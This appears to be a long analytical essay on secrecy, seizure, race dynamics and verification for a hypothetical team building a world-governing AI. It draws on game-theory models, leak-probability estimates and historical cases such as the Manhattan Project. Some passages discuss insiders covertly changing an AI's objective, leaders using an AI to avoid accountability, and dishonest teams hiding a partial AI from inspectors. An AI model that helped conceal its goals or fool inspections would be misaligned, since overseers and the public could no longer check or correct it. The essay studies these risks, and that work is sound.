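To seize a project, a government needs a reason, the project's location, and some idea of whether it is worth taking yet. Bostrom argues that openness can help or hinder a government, depending on what the developer discloses. If a project publishes its capabilities, a government can see exactly when and where it would have to step in to keep control of advanced AI. If the project publishes its science and source code, developers in many countries will have them, and a government can no longer gain control of the technology by taking over one laboratory. Bostrom adds that a habit of openness may make researchers more hostile to government control.

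A team that feared only seizure might therefore publish its methods and hide its results. But publishing the methods would give rivals ideas they would otherwise have to steal. Yudkowsky's open-source licence of 2000 had the same drawback. If a team publishes its code to protect itself from its own government, it also helps foreign governments.

Published code also protects less than it may seem to. Elsewhere in the same article, Bostrom argues that if everyone has the same algorithms, success depends more on computing power, which governments can control more easily than ideas. He does not settle whether openness would increase or reduce the influence of existing powers, because that depends on whether hardware or software holds back progress. He wrote this in 2017, before training runs cost tens of millions of dollars. Today a government that occupied the team's data centre would get both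 the chips and the finished weights, and copies of the source code abroad would not let anyone else run the AI.

Lawfully hiding capabilities from a government is also becoming harder. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence research institute RUSI, says that an executive order has strengthened the state's claim to see and assess a model before anyone else does. A developer that complies gives its government the information Bostrom describes, while one that conceals its best model can keep that information back for a while but gives the government a grievance if it finds out.

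The previous section's calculation shows how much that grievance might matter. A government gains by attempting a seizure when *w*(1 − *qc*) > *k*, where *w* is the chance of success, *q* is its trust in the team, *c* is the value it places on an honest CEV, and *k* is the cost of trying. With the same values as before (*w* = 0.2, *c* = 0.8, *k* = 0.1), it leaves the project alone if *q* is above 0.625. Secrecy prevents an attempt while the government doesn't know about the project, but discovery makes an attempt more attractive if it lowers the government's trust. For example, if its trust would be 0.7 in a project that had announced itself but 0.5 in one it found in hiding, it would leave the first alone and try to seize the second.

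A team could instead involve its government early. The government could then help protect the weights from foreign spies, and perhaps a company could reach RAND's level 5 only with such help. But the officials guarding the project would also be well placed to seize it. The team may therefore have to accept a higher risk of seizure to reduce the risk of theft, while keeping the project secret from its government lowers the risk of seizure and raises the risk of theft.

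### Quiet seizure

The chief executive, the owner or a few senior engineers could also take control of a project from within, and secrecy would make this easier. The customers and shareholders of a well-known company would notice if soldiers entered its offices, and some of them would go to court. But no outsider would know if the chief executive of a secret project told three engineers to change the AI's objective.

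Officials could take over a secret project in much the same way. In his essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo suggests that a president who was in on the secret could help prevent leaks and could suppress or discredit anyone who spoke out. Other parts of the government probably couldn't close the project without the president's approval. The president would lack the expertise to judge the AI's safety, and would hesitate to consult many specialists because each might leak. Kokotajlo worries mostly about how few people would then be checking the AI, but there would also be nobody outside the group to stop them from keeping it for themselves.

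A project's leaders could try to keep power without having planned to from the start. Kokotajlo imagines leaders who made reckless decisions during the project and fear that they will stand trial if they give up power. They ask their AI how to avoid a trial. An impartial AI might refuse to help, but these leaders could still change it before launch.

In the same inequality, secrecy lowers *k* for anyone who already knows about the project, because seizing it would cause no public outcry. If *k* falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and the other values stay the same, even officials whose trust in the team is 0.9 would gain by taking over.

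Good security can provide some protection against insiders. RAND's higher levels include vetting investors and other people with influence, which is directly relevant to seizure by an owner. For the most sensitive ideas, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that no one should have access alone. They rely mainly on *compartmentalization*, dividing a project so that each person sees only the part they need. At their fourth level, no single insider should be able to obtain all the important ideas. At the fifth, nobody may work in two of the most sensitive compartments, and staff might have to live on site. They recognize that compartmentalization is hard on AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas.

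Compartmentalization that stops a spy would also make it harder for an honest engineer to notice a coup. Someone who works on the AI's objective might never see the procedure for launching it, and someone who handles the launch might not know the objective. The leaders can see all of this work. At the fourth level, the study also lists *canary traps*, in which a company gives different employees slightly different false information so that it can trace a leak. These could catch a thief, but a whistleblower could not be sure that the document she had copied was true. Compartmentalization therefore fits a project whose leaders are trustworthy and whose staff might not be, but outsiders have at least as much reason to worry about this team's leaders as about its staff.

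### A secret that Stalin knew

The Manhattan Project is the usual example of a huge secret project that succeeded. It employed about 125,000 people, and the public learned what they had been making only when the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945 and then released the official Smyth Report. Kokotajlo says instead that the project fooled Congress but not the Soviet Union. He cites no source, but the historical evidence largely supports his claim. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed details of the bomb's design to Soviet intelligence, while most members of Congress had voted to fund the project without knowing it existed.

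The bomb project was easier to hide from Congress than from Stalin. Legislators had no particular reason to suspect that it existed, while Soviet intelligence was looking for such a project and needed only a few well-placed sources. Once it had them, it also wanted the secret kept, so its success did not show up as a leak. The project's managers could therefore believe that their secrecy was working when it had already failed against the rival they most needed to keep out.

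The Soviet Union stole information about the atomic bomb, but it still had to produce plutonium and build the weapon. It tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans. A thief who copied an AI's weights would not need to build comparable factories. The atomic precedent may therefore make AI secrets look safer than they are, because equally skilled espionage would do its damage much sooner.

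### The chance that somebody talks

Spies aside, an employee might simply tell the public. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a mathematical model of this risk, which he used to argue that a faked moon landing would have come to light long ago. Suppose that *N* people share a secret and that each has the same small chance *p* of exposing it in any year, whether by accident or on purpose. If they act independently, the chance that the secret is out after *t* years is approximately

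*P* = 1 − exp(−*Npt*).

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that came out. One was PRISM, the American internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed after about six years. Another was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated for 25 years after penicillin had become the obvious remedy. The third was bad forensic science at the FBI, which a whistleblower exposed six years after the bureau learned of it. For each, Grimes assumed at least an even chance of exposure by the time it happened, and solved for *p*. He got about 4.1 in a million for PRISM, 4.2 for Tuskegee and 245 for the FBI.

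The lowest and highest values lead to very different forecasts:

| Size and duration of the secret | Chance of exposure at the lowest *p* | Chance of exposure at the highest *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 500 people for two years | 0.4% | 22% |
| 125,000 people for three years | 78% | almost 100% |

Grimes's own formula replaces *Np* with 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the chance that at least one person exposes the secret in a given year. This changes the 22% to 21% and the 78% to 70%. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the formula also caps the expected number of exposures at one a year, so even a secret shared by everyone on Earth would have a 37% chance of lasting twelve months. The simpler formula does not have this problem.

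Five weeks after publication, Grimes (2016) corrected a different mistake in *Correction*. His equations had treated the yearly risk as constant even when the number of people who knew the secret changed. He replaced the constant with a sum over time, and his later paper *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses the new version. The forecasts in the table assume groups of constant size, so the correction does not affect them. It would matter to an AI project that replaced its staff with AI. By the simple formula, a team that shrank steadily from 500 people to 100 over two years would run the same risk as a constant team of 300, or 14% at the highest *p*. But this assumes that the people who leave forget what they know, and if they don't, *N* stays at 500.

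The philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022) makes a more serious objection in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, that Grimes used only three cases and all three had come to light. Such a sample leaves out secrets that were never exposed, so it may make people look worse at keeping secrets than they are. Grimes also counted whole organizations. For PRISM he counted all 30,000 staff of the National Security Agency, most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme, and this makes people look better at keeping secrets. If only 300 had known, *p* would be a hundred times as high, and a team of 500 would have a 34% chance of exposure within two years.

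The two errors work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. For the 500-person team, though, the highest value of *p* seems a better guide than the lowest, and it gives a roughly one in five chance of exposure over two years. Grimes got the lowest value by spreading the risk over thousands of people who had nothing to reveal, whereas most of the AI team would probably know what it was building. The same reasoning explains how the Manhattan Project could last three years despite a forecast 78% chance of exposure, since most of its workers did not know they were making a bomb.

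Hagen's other main point, which favours secrecy, is that a conspiracy can succeed even if it is exposed later, as long as it stays secret until the conspirators have what they want. The team therefore has to stay hidden only until launch. The highest *p* gives a 6% chance of exposure over the last six months of work. Many teams would accept that risk if employees were the only danger.

### Signs outside the building

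Grimes deliberately left out discovery by outsiders. To include it, let *r* be the yearly rate at which they find the project by other means. The formula becomes

*P* = 1 − exp(−(*Np* + *r*)*t*).

If a foreign intelligence service has an even chance of finding the project each year, *r* is about 0.69. The service then has a 29% chance of finding it within six months and a 75% chance within two years, even if every employee is perfectly discreet. At that rate, it matters very little whether *p* is 4 or 245 in a million.

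A large AI project also leaves physical traces. Its chips come from a small number of manufacturers, who know how many they have delivered and to whom. Its data centre draws so much electricity that the power company has to plan for it, and satellites can photograph the site during construction. A project on the scale of today's leading laboratories could not hide all these traces from a government that was looking for them.

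But these signs show how much computing power a company has and give little evidence of what it is for. A company with millions of customers has an innocent explanation for a very large data centre, and the building looks the same from above whether the machines inside answer customers' questions or train an AI to govern the world. The 500-person team could therefore hide its goal and progress much more easily than an independent project could hide its existence. Kokotajlo thinks a company could train a human-level AI in secret within the next few years, unless the AI had to learn from millions of conversations with customers, since the company would then have to let customers use it.

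Hiring can also expose a secret project. Bostrom notes that AI researchers like to work where they can publish, partly because publications make them more attractive to other employers. A secret project has to do without some of them or pay them to give up publishing, and when well-known researchers stop publishing, their colleagues notice. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, concluded that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

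### Hiding from the public and hiding from rivals

Kokotajlo expects the Chinese government to learn about an American human-level AI project whether or not the American public does. He argues that announcing the project's capabilities would mostly tell China what it already knew. If he is right, secrecy hides the project from people who might object to it, but not from a government that might steal from it.

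The atomic bomb is only one case, but there are general reasons to expect the pattern. Hagen observes that a secret can survive many small leaks if most people don't believe them or feel unable to act on them. An intelligence service that hears the same rumours can recruit an employee or break into a computer to check them. The public also needs to learn enough to agree on a response, while a thief can act alone.

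The pattern applies less well to rivals without spies. A foreign state may discover the project on its own, but a smaller company or a university laboratory might learn of it only from an announcement. Knowing that an approach works can save such a rival months of trying others, even if the announcement contains no technical detail. Knowing about a project also doesn't give a rival its weights. A government that knew the 500-person team's whole plan would still have to get past the team's guards to take the weights, and publishing the plan would not make that easier.

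Secrecy thus gives the team little protection against the states most able to steal its AI. It works better against a home government that has not started looking, since that government may have no agents inside the company and no reason to send any. But this protection lasts only until an employee talks or an official notices the project, and the government would then find that the team had hidden a plan to replace it.

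## Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous

Even a rival that steals and seizes nothing can endanger the 500-person team's plan by skipping safety tests to launch its own AI sooner. If the team publishes its methods, its rivals can work faster. News of its progress alone gives them little technical help, but may lead them to take more risks, or fewer.

### Less time for safety

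Bostrom is mainly concerned about developers sharing methods. If they all had the same algorithms and code, more of them would be close to the front, and a leader with a small lead can't pause to finish its safety work, as the team's example showed. Bostrom adds that among many projects close behind, at least one would probably go ahead without adequate safeguards, so the team would have to plan for its most reckless rival rather than a typical one. A large group would also find it harder to agree on restraint.

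A small lead also rules out safety measures that make the AI perform worse. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Even a nine-month lead is short by this standard. If better methods halved the cost of running an AI every eight months, the rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cited for computing power, nine months of progress would offset a slowdown of slightly more than twofold. Offsetting a hundredfold slowdown would take about four and a half years.

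But the handicap might only have to last a short time. Bostrom suggests that a leader could use its lead to bring about a singleton, which could permanently prevent anyone from launching faster but less safe AIs. A world-governing AI is supposed to have that power. The team could therefore accept a slow AI, as long as it could still stop the other projects before they finished.

Bostrom thinks publishing early does less harm, because ideas released long before the final stage would have spread by then anyway. The 500-person team already has a working AI, so it is in the final stage.

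Bostrom considers openness about capabilities separately from openness about science and code, and he calls its effects mixed. It would help society prepare, but it might also make developers race harder. The worry about racing comes from a mathematical model he had helped build.

### A race between teams that can cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ* with every value equally likely. The team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

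A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between the teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

For the 500-person team, one unit of safety is six months of work. If *µ* is 2, differences in capability can put one team up to a year ahead of another, twice what a team could gain by skipping all its safety work. If *µ* is 1, that lead is at most six months.

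For each of three states of information, Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the *Nash equilibrium*, in which no team would do better by changing only its own safety level. The explanations below are for two teams.

With **no information**, neither team knows any capability, even its own, so both choose the same *s* and each wins half the time. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *es*. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it adds a risk *ε* of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *es*/*µ* = 1/2, so each team chooses *s* = *µ*/(2*e*), or complete safety if that number is above 1. With *n* teams, the 2 becomes *n*.

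With **private information**, each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rival's. Lowering safety by *ε* raises the chance of winning by *ε*/((1 − *s*′)*µ*), where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The loss is the added risk in cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability *x*/*µ*. The gain and the loss balance when *es* = *x*(1 − *s*′). The solution is *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), again up to a maximum of 1, so more capable teams choose more safety.

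With **public information**, both teams know both capabilities, and only the gap *Δ* between them matters. If the stronger team chooses safety *s*, the weaker team can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − *Δ*, so overtaking is worth at most *s* − *Δ*. Letting the stronger team win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The weaker team therefore lets the stronger team win as long as *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*, and the stronger team chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, or complete safety if *Δ* is larger than *e*.

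The risk of disaster is the average of 1 − *s* for the winning team. With *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, for example, the more capable of two teams has an average capability of 4/3. In the private state, it sets its safety level at half its capability, so the risk is 1/3. The table gives the risks for this case and three others.

| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *µ* | No information | Private information | Public information |
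|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

Complete ignorance is the safest state in every row, and Armstrong and his co-authors presented this as a case of true information doing harm. In 2013 they thought that AI researchers were close to this state, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. The 500-person team can't return to it, because it has a working AI and knows roughly how much work is left. If it keeps its progress secret, it gets the private state, so it can choose only between the last two columns.

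Secrecy is safer in the first row and disclosure in the last. At an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give equal risks when *µ* is about 1.67, and disclosure is safer below that. In the private state, the winner takes large risks only if both teams are weak, because a strong team would have won and been careful. In the public state, the winner takes large risks if the teams are close in capability, however strong they are. As *µ* grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close, so secrecy is safer when capability matters a lot. When capability matters less, weak teams are common. If enmity is also low, a weak team that can see it is behind will often let its rival finish, whereas in the private state it would have taken large risks.

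### What the team's disclosures would change

If disclosure cuts the team's lead to five months, as in the earlier example, the danger also depends on whether the rival would want to overtake. Suppose the rival knows that the team will launch after six months. The rival will have a working AI after five, so it can win only by launching with less than a month of safety work done, which gives it at most a one in six chance of avoiding disaster. If *e* is 0.5, waiting is worth 0.5 to the rival and overtaking is worth less than 0.17, so it waits, and the team can do all its safety work despite the short lead. If *e* is 1, waiting is worth nothing to the rival, so it would try to overtake, and the team has to launch after five months with a sixth of the safety work undone.

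Openness about goals affects *e*, because what a rival loses by coming second depends on what the winner's AI will do. If a rival reasons like the government in the seizure calculation, the team's success is worth *qc* to it, where *q* is its trust in the team and *c* is now the value of an honest CEV, not capability. So *e* = 1 − *qc*. Suppose *c* is 0.8, *µ* is 2 and both teams see each other in this way. With complete trust, *e* is 0.2, and the risk is 0.12 if both hide their progress and 0.10 if both reveal it. If each team gives the other an even chance of being honest, *e* is 0.6, and the risk is 0.21 if both hide their progress and 0.27 if both reveal it. Without any trust, *e* is 1, and the risks are 0.33 and 0.42, as in the table's first row. An impartial goal therefore makes the race much safer if rivals believe in it, but revealing progress too lowers the risk only in the first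 of these three cases.

Publishing the science can raise the risk more than publishing the progress, because it can bring more teams to the front of the race. With *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 and five teams, the risk is about 0.67 in both the private and the public state. Increasing the number of teams from two to five therefore adds at least 0.25 to the risk, while moving from secrecy to disclosure with two teams adds 0.08. Extra teams aren't always harmful in the private state, because if capability matters enough, they make it less likely that the winner is a weak team that gambled.

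The model leaves out some things that matter to the 500-person team. It assumes all teams have the same kind of information, so it does not cover a team that hides its progress from a rival that publishes. It also does not let teams choose what to reveal. If they could, a team far ahead would want to say so, since its rival would then give way, while a team with a narrow lead would keep quiet. Rivals would soon learn to treat silence as a sign of a close race, and secrecy would lose some of its benefit. Armstrong and his co-authors also note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust teams need to merge or agree on common aims.

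### When the better team does not always win

In this model, a team that is ahead by a day wins as surely as one that is ahead by a year. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, changed that assumption and got a different answer about openness. They write of two states developing a dangerous military technology, but the payoffs are the same as before. If *k* is a competitor's capability minus its safety level, the first competitor wins with probability

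1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

The number *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. If *m* is 0, the winner is random. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer always wins, and the model becomes Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's. With a performance lead of 0.1, which would be about 18 days for the 500-person team, the leader wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 10 and 99% if *m* is 50.

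Here, revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. If competitors learn that they are far apart, the weaker one has little reason to cut corners and the stronger one can relax. If they learn that they are close, they may sacrifice a lot of safety to get ahead. Which effect is larger depends on how much a competitor gains by cutting corners. For two equal competitors, a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by *m*/4 times the size of the cut. Balancing this gain against the extra risk gives a safety level of 2/(*me*), up to a maximum of 1. If enmity (*e*) is 0.9, two teams that know they are equal choose a safety level of 0.74 when *m* is 3, 0.37 when it is 6 and 0.11 when it is 20. The public state is dangerous because of close races, and even these are fairly safe when luck plays a large enough part.

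Safety changes less with *m* in the private state, because teams don't know whether they are in a close race. As luck becomes more important, the public state gets safer faster than the private one. In the article's main example, with *µ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above. The difference can be small even in a very decisive race. With the same values, the formulas of Armstrong and his co-authors put the risk at 0.49 in both states in the extreme case where the better performer always wins.

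The earlier warning about openness therefore applies only to races in which small advantages decide the outcome. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small advantages to matter little early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and much more near the end. They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb required ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results on fission. By 1942, American and British officials could forecast fairly well how long the work would take. Spending rose sharply, and the United States went on to test a bomb although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

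The 500-person team is close to finishing. A rival nine months behind may be less certain of its own path, but would become much more certain on learning that somebody had succeeded. On this view, the team would have done best to reveal its progress years earlier and should keep quiet now, unless its lead is too large for any rival to overtake.

The article's other historical cases fit less well. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and his co-authors count this as a race under private information because nobody could check the boast. They think proof of a large Soviet lead might have prevented the race. But the Americans believed they were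 far behind, and they sped up instead of giving way. The United States could also benefit from missiles even if it got them second, unlike a team racing to launch the only AI that will govern the world.

The launch of Sputnik in the same year is a better example of a public demonstration starting a race. The United States had given its satellite programme low priority before the launch, but put a satellite into orbit four months after it. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race, though its neighbours had no comparable programmes to race with.

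Secrecy can also cause a race when the rival is weak. The Manhattan Project's scientists feared a German bomb that Germany was not close to building, and Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known this. Suppose the 500-person team's rival is three years behind but doesn't know where the team stands. The rival may cut corners because it thinks it can still win. Learning that the team is far ahead could make the rival more careful, if it can believe the news and does not dread the team winning.

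Emery-Xu and his co-authors also considered races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster before anyone wins. This possibility makes the race more dangerous, whatever the teams know about each other's progress. The loser is usually the less careful team, and each team suffers only part of the harm its carelessness causes. The 500-person team might finish all its safety work, keep its lead, and still suffer from an accident in its rival's laboratory.

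### When rivals can respond to each other

In both models, each team chooses its safety level once. Real developers can watch each other and change course, so information can also help them hold back. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

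Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, begin with this exchange and ask what would make two such firms stop. In their model, each firm keeps improving its technology until it stops for good, and a disaster that ruins both remains possible as long as either continues. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too. If the delay in finding out is long enough, a firm that stopped would keep falling behind until its rival reacted, so both may race forever, in which case disaster is certain.

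But faster news does not always help. Suppose each firm suspects that the other might be a fanatic that will never stop. If they trust each other very little, they race no matter what they can observe. With moderate trust, faster news can at first make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped than stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when the news is faster still.

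A second model, published two months later in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms slow down and speed up again at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the fastest speed at which a firm can improve its AI. The risk of disaster begins when the more advanced AI gets ahead of safety research. Firms that *pace* their work keep level with safety research and run no risk. If the danger of going faster is slight, both firms race. If it is very great, both can keep to a safe pace without any threat of retaliation. If the danger is moderate, each firm holds back because it expects that racing would provoke its rival to race too.

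The threat works only if the rival finds out in time. If the rival learns of a firm's progress only when the firm releases its model, after a delay *L*, a firm that secretly raced will have gained a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), which it can keep. If *L* is the three to nine months that Kokotajlo guessed for companies' announcements, and safety research moves at half the maximum speed, a firm that cheats gains a lead of one and a half to four and a half months. In the middle range of danger, firms can restrain each other only up to a certain delay, beyond which cheating becomes worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example to an evaluator such as METR working inside the company. This would make restraint possible but not guarantee it, since racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay.

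This is the best theoretical case for disclosing progress, but it applies poorly to a team that is about to launch a world-governing AI. The firms in the model expect to earn profits for many years, so each has something to lose if its rival starts racing. A team that could finish within the delay would have nothing to fear, because nobody could race against it once its AI governed the world. The threat of a race could restrain a team only earlier, while every project was still far enough from finishing for a rival's response to matter. By working in secret until it had a nine-month lead, the 500-person team would already have done the racing that mutual restraint is supposed to prevent.

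### Whether rivals have any speed to add

All these models depend on how rivals would react to news, and Kokotajlo has changed his mind about that. In his essay for the AI Futures Project, he writes that he used to oppose openness because it would cause an intense race, and a developer that cut corners or used its AI to seize power might win. He now thinks this race is largely happening anyway, and that announcing a milestone would make little difference because rivals "will be racing pretty much as hard as they can regardless". He thinks only an international agreement could slow them down much.

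If rivals have already cut their safety work as far as they are willing to, news of the team's progress can't make them cut it further. But Kokotajlo gives no measurements, and his main example is the Chinese government, which has spies. One commenter on the essay asked about other American companies, which probably spy on each other much less than the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. The commenter thought an announcement could show these companies which line of research to follow and help them persuade investors to pay for it. Giving thousands of outside researchers access to a secret model, as Kokotajlo proposes, could also let competitors copy it by distillation. Another participant replied that people in the industry and their investors mostly know what is going on already, while the public can dismiss rumours as hype.

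OpenAI's conduct suggests that companies can work faster than they usually do. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's best, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that his company would bring some releases forward. In December 2025, soon after Google released Gemini 3, he declared a "code red" and told staff to put other projects aside and improve ChatGPT. A company already working as fast as it could would have had no releases to bring forward, though moving a release date or reassigning staff isn't the same as developing more powerful AI sooner. In both cases, OpenAI was also responding to a rival's product that customers could already use, and a secret system might cause more or less alarm.

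Neither case shows that OpenAI did less safety work, though its written policy comes closer to showing that. In April 2025 the company revised its safety framework to let it adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company with such a rule responds to how careful its rivals are as well as how advanced they are. If the 500-person team announced a powerful AI without mentioning its safety work, competitors could treat the announcement as a reason to lower their own standards.

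Fudenberg and Koh note that after Amodei argued in September 2026 for slowing the development of AI capabilities, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Company leaders give up little by making such statements, and rivals can't tell from them whether a company has slowed down.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how individuals behave in a race. Participants were paired and chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them a step and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. That risk could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

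The two researchers had predicted that players would behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 participants and found that players tended to copy their opponents. The odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players also seemed to take more risks when they were behind, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis, and only for players whose own last choice had been safe.

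The copying suggests that seeing a rival cut corners makes people do the same, and that seeing a rival take care could have the opposite effect. But the experiment did not compare players who could see their opponents' progress with players who could not, which is the choice the 500-person team faces. Players who took risks also endangered only themselves, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. The players were competing for small sums and had no investors, colleagues or government to answer to.

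A participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's essay said that the whole case for hiding progress assumes companies spend more on safety when their rivals are further behind. If a leading company uses its extra months to make its AI more powerful, protecting its lead makes nobody safer. The 500-person team says it needs six of its nine months for safety work, but if it works in secret, outsiders can't see whether it uses them that way. Someone in the same discussion suggested that information should flow from reckless companies to careful ones but not the reverse. A team that followed this advice would have to judge how careful each rival was, and its rivals would have to judge the team without seeing its work.

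## Why an impartiality claim needs outside checking

The 500-person team could be lying when it announces that its AI will treat everyone alike. It could also be honest but wrong about its own AI, in which case the announcement would still mislead people.

### Statements that cost nothing

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses a hiring example to explain when people should believe such statements. A company called Rayco has one job that needs high ability and another that suits someone of low ability, and only the applicant, Sally, knows which she has. If Sally prefers the job that matches her ability, she has no reason to lie, so Rayco can simply ask her. But if the hard job pays better and she wants it either way, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it,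 and Rayco learns nothing from her claim. In the example, Rayco then does best to give her the easy job, so Sally loses out if she does have high ability, because she cannot prove it.

A team with an impartial AI wants the world to accept it, and so does a team whose AI secretly serves its makers, so both will announce that their AI is impartial. Wolitzky (2024) states the general rule in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory: if the speaker always wants the same one of two responses, cheap talk carries no information. A team's announcement would be convincing only if it said that the AI favoured its makers, since no team would gain by saying so falsely.

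The speaker's and listener's interests often conflict only in part. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a speaker who wants the listener to believe something slightly different from the truth. They found that the speaker can then communicate only in broad categories, and conveys more information when their interests are closer.

Suppose the team has finished some fraction of its safety work, with every fraction from 0 to 1 equally likely, and always wants outsiders to think the fraction is 0.1 higher than it is. In the standard version of the model, each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the outsiders' guess and the guess that side wants. Outsiders would not believe an exact figure, because they would expect the team to exaggerate. But the team can credibly tell them whether the fraction is above or below 0.3, and they would then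 guess the middle of that range, 0.65 or 0.15. A team that has done 0.2 of the work wants them to guess 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully reports the lower range. If the team wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, nothing it says about the fraction is credible.

Outsiders can use this result only if they know how far the team's interests differ from their own, which is the main thing they don't know about a team that may be planning to rule them.

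### Trust without an inspection

Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than the theory predicts. A company caught lying could also lose its customers, and its leaders could go to prison. But these penalties only work if somebody exposes the lie while courts and customers still have power over the liars. If the AI takes charge and serves its makers, nobody will be able to punish them. Penalties therefore deter a lie about the AI's impartiality less than almost any other lie, and Hibbard's point about temptation still applies.

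Outsiders could also question several members of the team separately. Wolitzky describes a case in which a listener hears from two advisers and, if they disagree, does something both dislike. If one adviser is honest, the other has no reason to lie. Outsiders might similarly threaten to oppose the launch if two of the team's engineers gave different accounts. But if both engineers hoped to benefit from a biased AI, they would agree on the same lie beforehand.

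A team's announcement that its AI is impartial gives outsiders little evidence that it is. Suppose that, of 1,000 similar teams, 700 have built an impartial AI, 200 have built a partial one by mistake, and 100 have deliberately built one that favours them. Outsiders who know only these figures would start with a 70% belief that any given team's AI is impartial. If all 1,000 teams announce that their AI is impartial, that belief stays at 70%. Even if 20 of the 100 dishonest teams refused to lie, it would rise only to 71%, because the mistaken teams would still make the claim in good faith.

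### What an inspection adds

Now suppose inspectors examine the AI with tests that pass 95% of impartial systems and 30% of partial ones. Of the 1,000 teams, 665 with an impartial AI and 90 with a partial one would pass. A pass therefore raises outsiders' confidence from 70% to 88%, and a failure lowers it to 14%.

The result of an inspection could change what a government does. In the earlier seizure calculation, a government with a 25% chance of success and the other values unchanged would attack if its trust in the team was below 75%. It would attack if the team only announced that its system was impartial, but not if the system passed an inspection. If the system failed, the government would attack even with a 12% chance of success. An honest team therefore takes a risk by agreeing to an inspection, because these tests wrongly fail one impartial system in twenty.

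Passing an inspection is better evidence of impartiality than an announcement only because impartial systems pass more often than partial ones. If the tests passed 95% of both kinds, outsiders' confidence that the system is impartial would stay at 70%. With the original pass rates, passing a second inspection would raise their confidence to 96%, provided that its errors were independent of those in the first. Two inspections that used the same tests would probably miss the same faults.

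Inspections can also be worse at catching deliberate cheating than the overall figure suggests, because dishonest teams, unlike mistaken ones, will try to hide their system's partiality from inspectors. Suppose that, of the 90 partial systems that pass, 60 belong to dishonest teams and 30 to mistaken ones. A pass then cuts the chance of an honest mistake from 20% to 4%, but the chance of deliberate cheating only from 10% to 8%.

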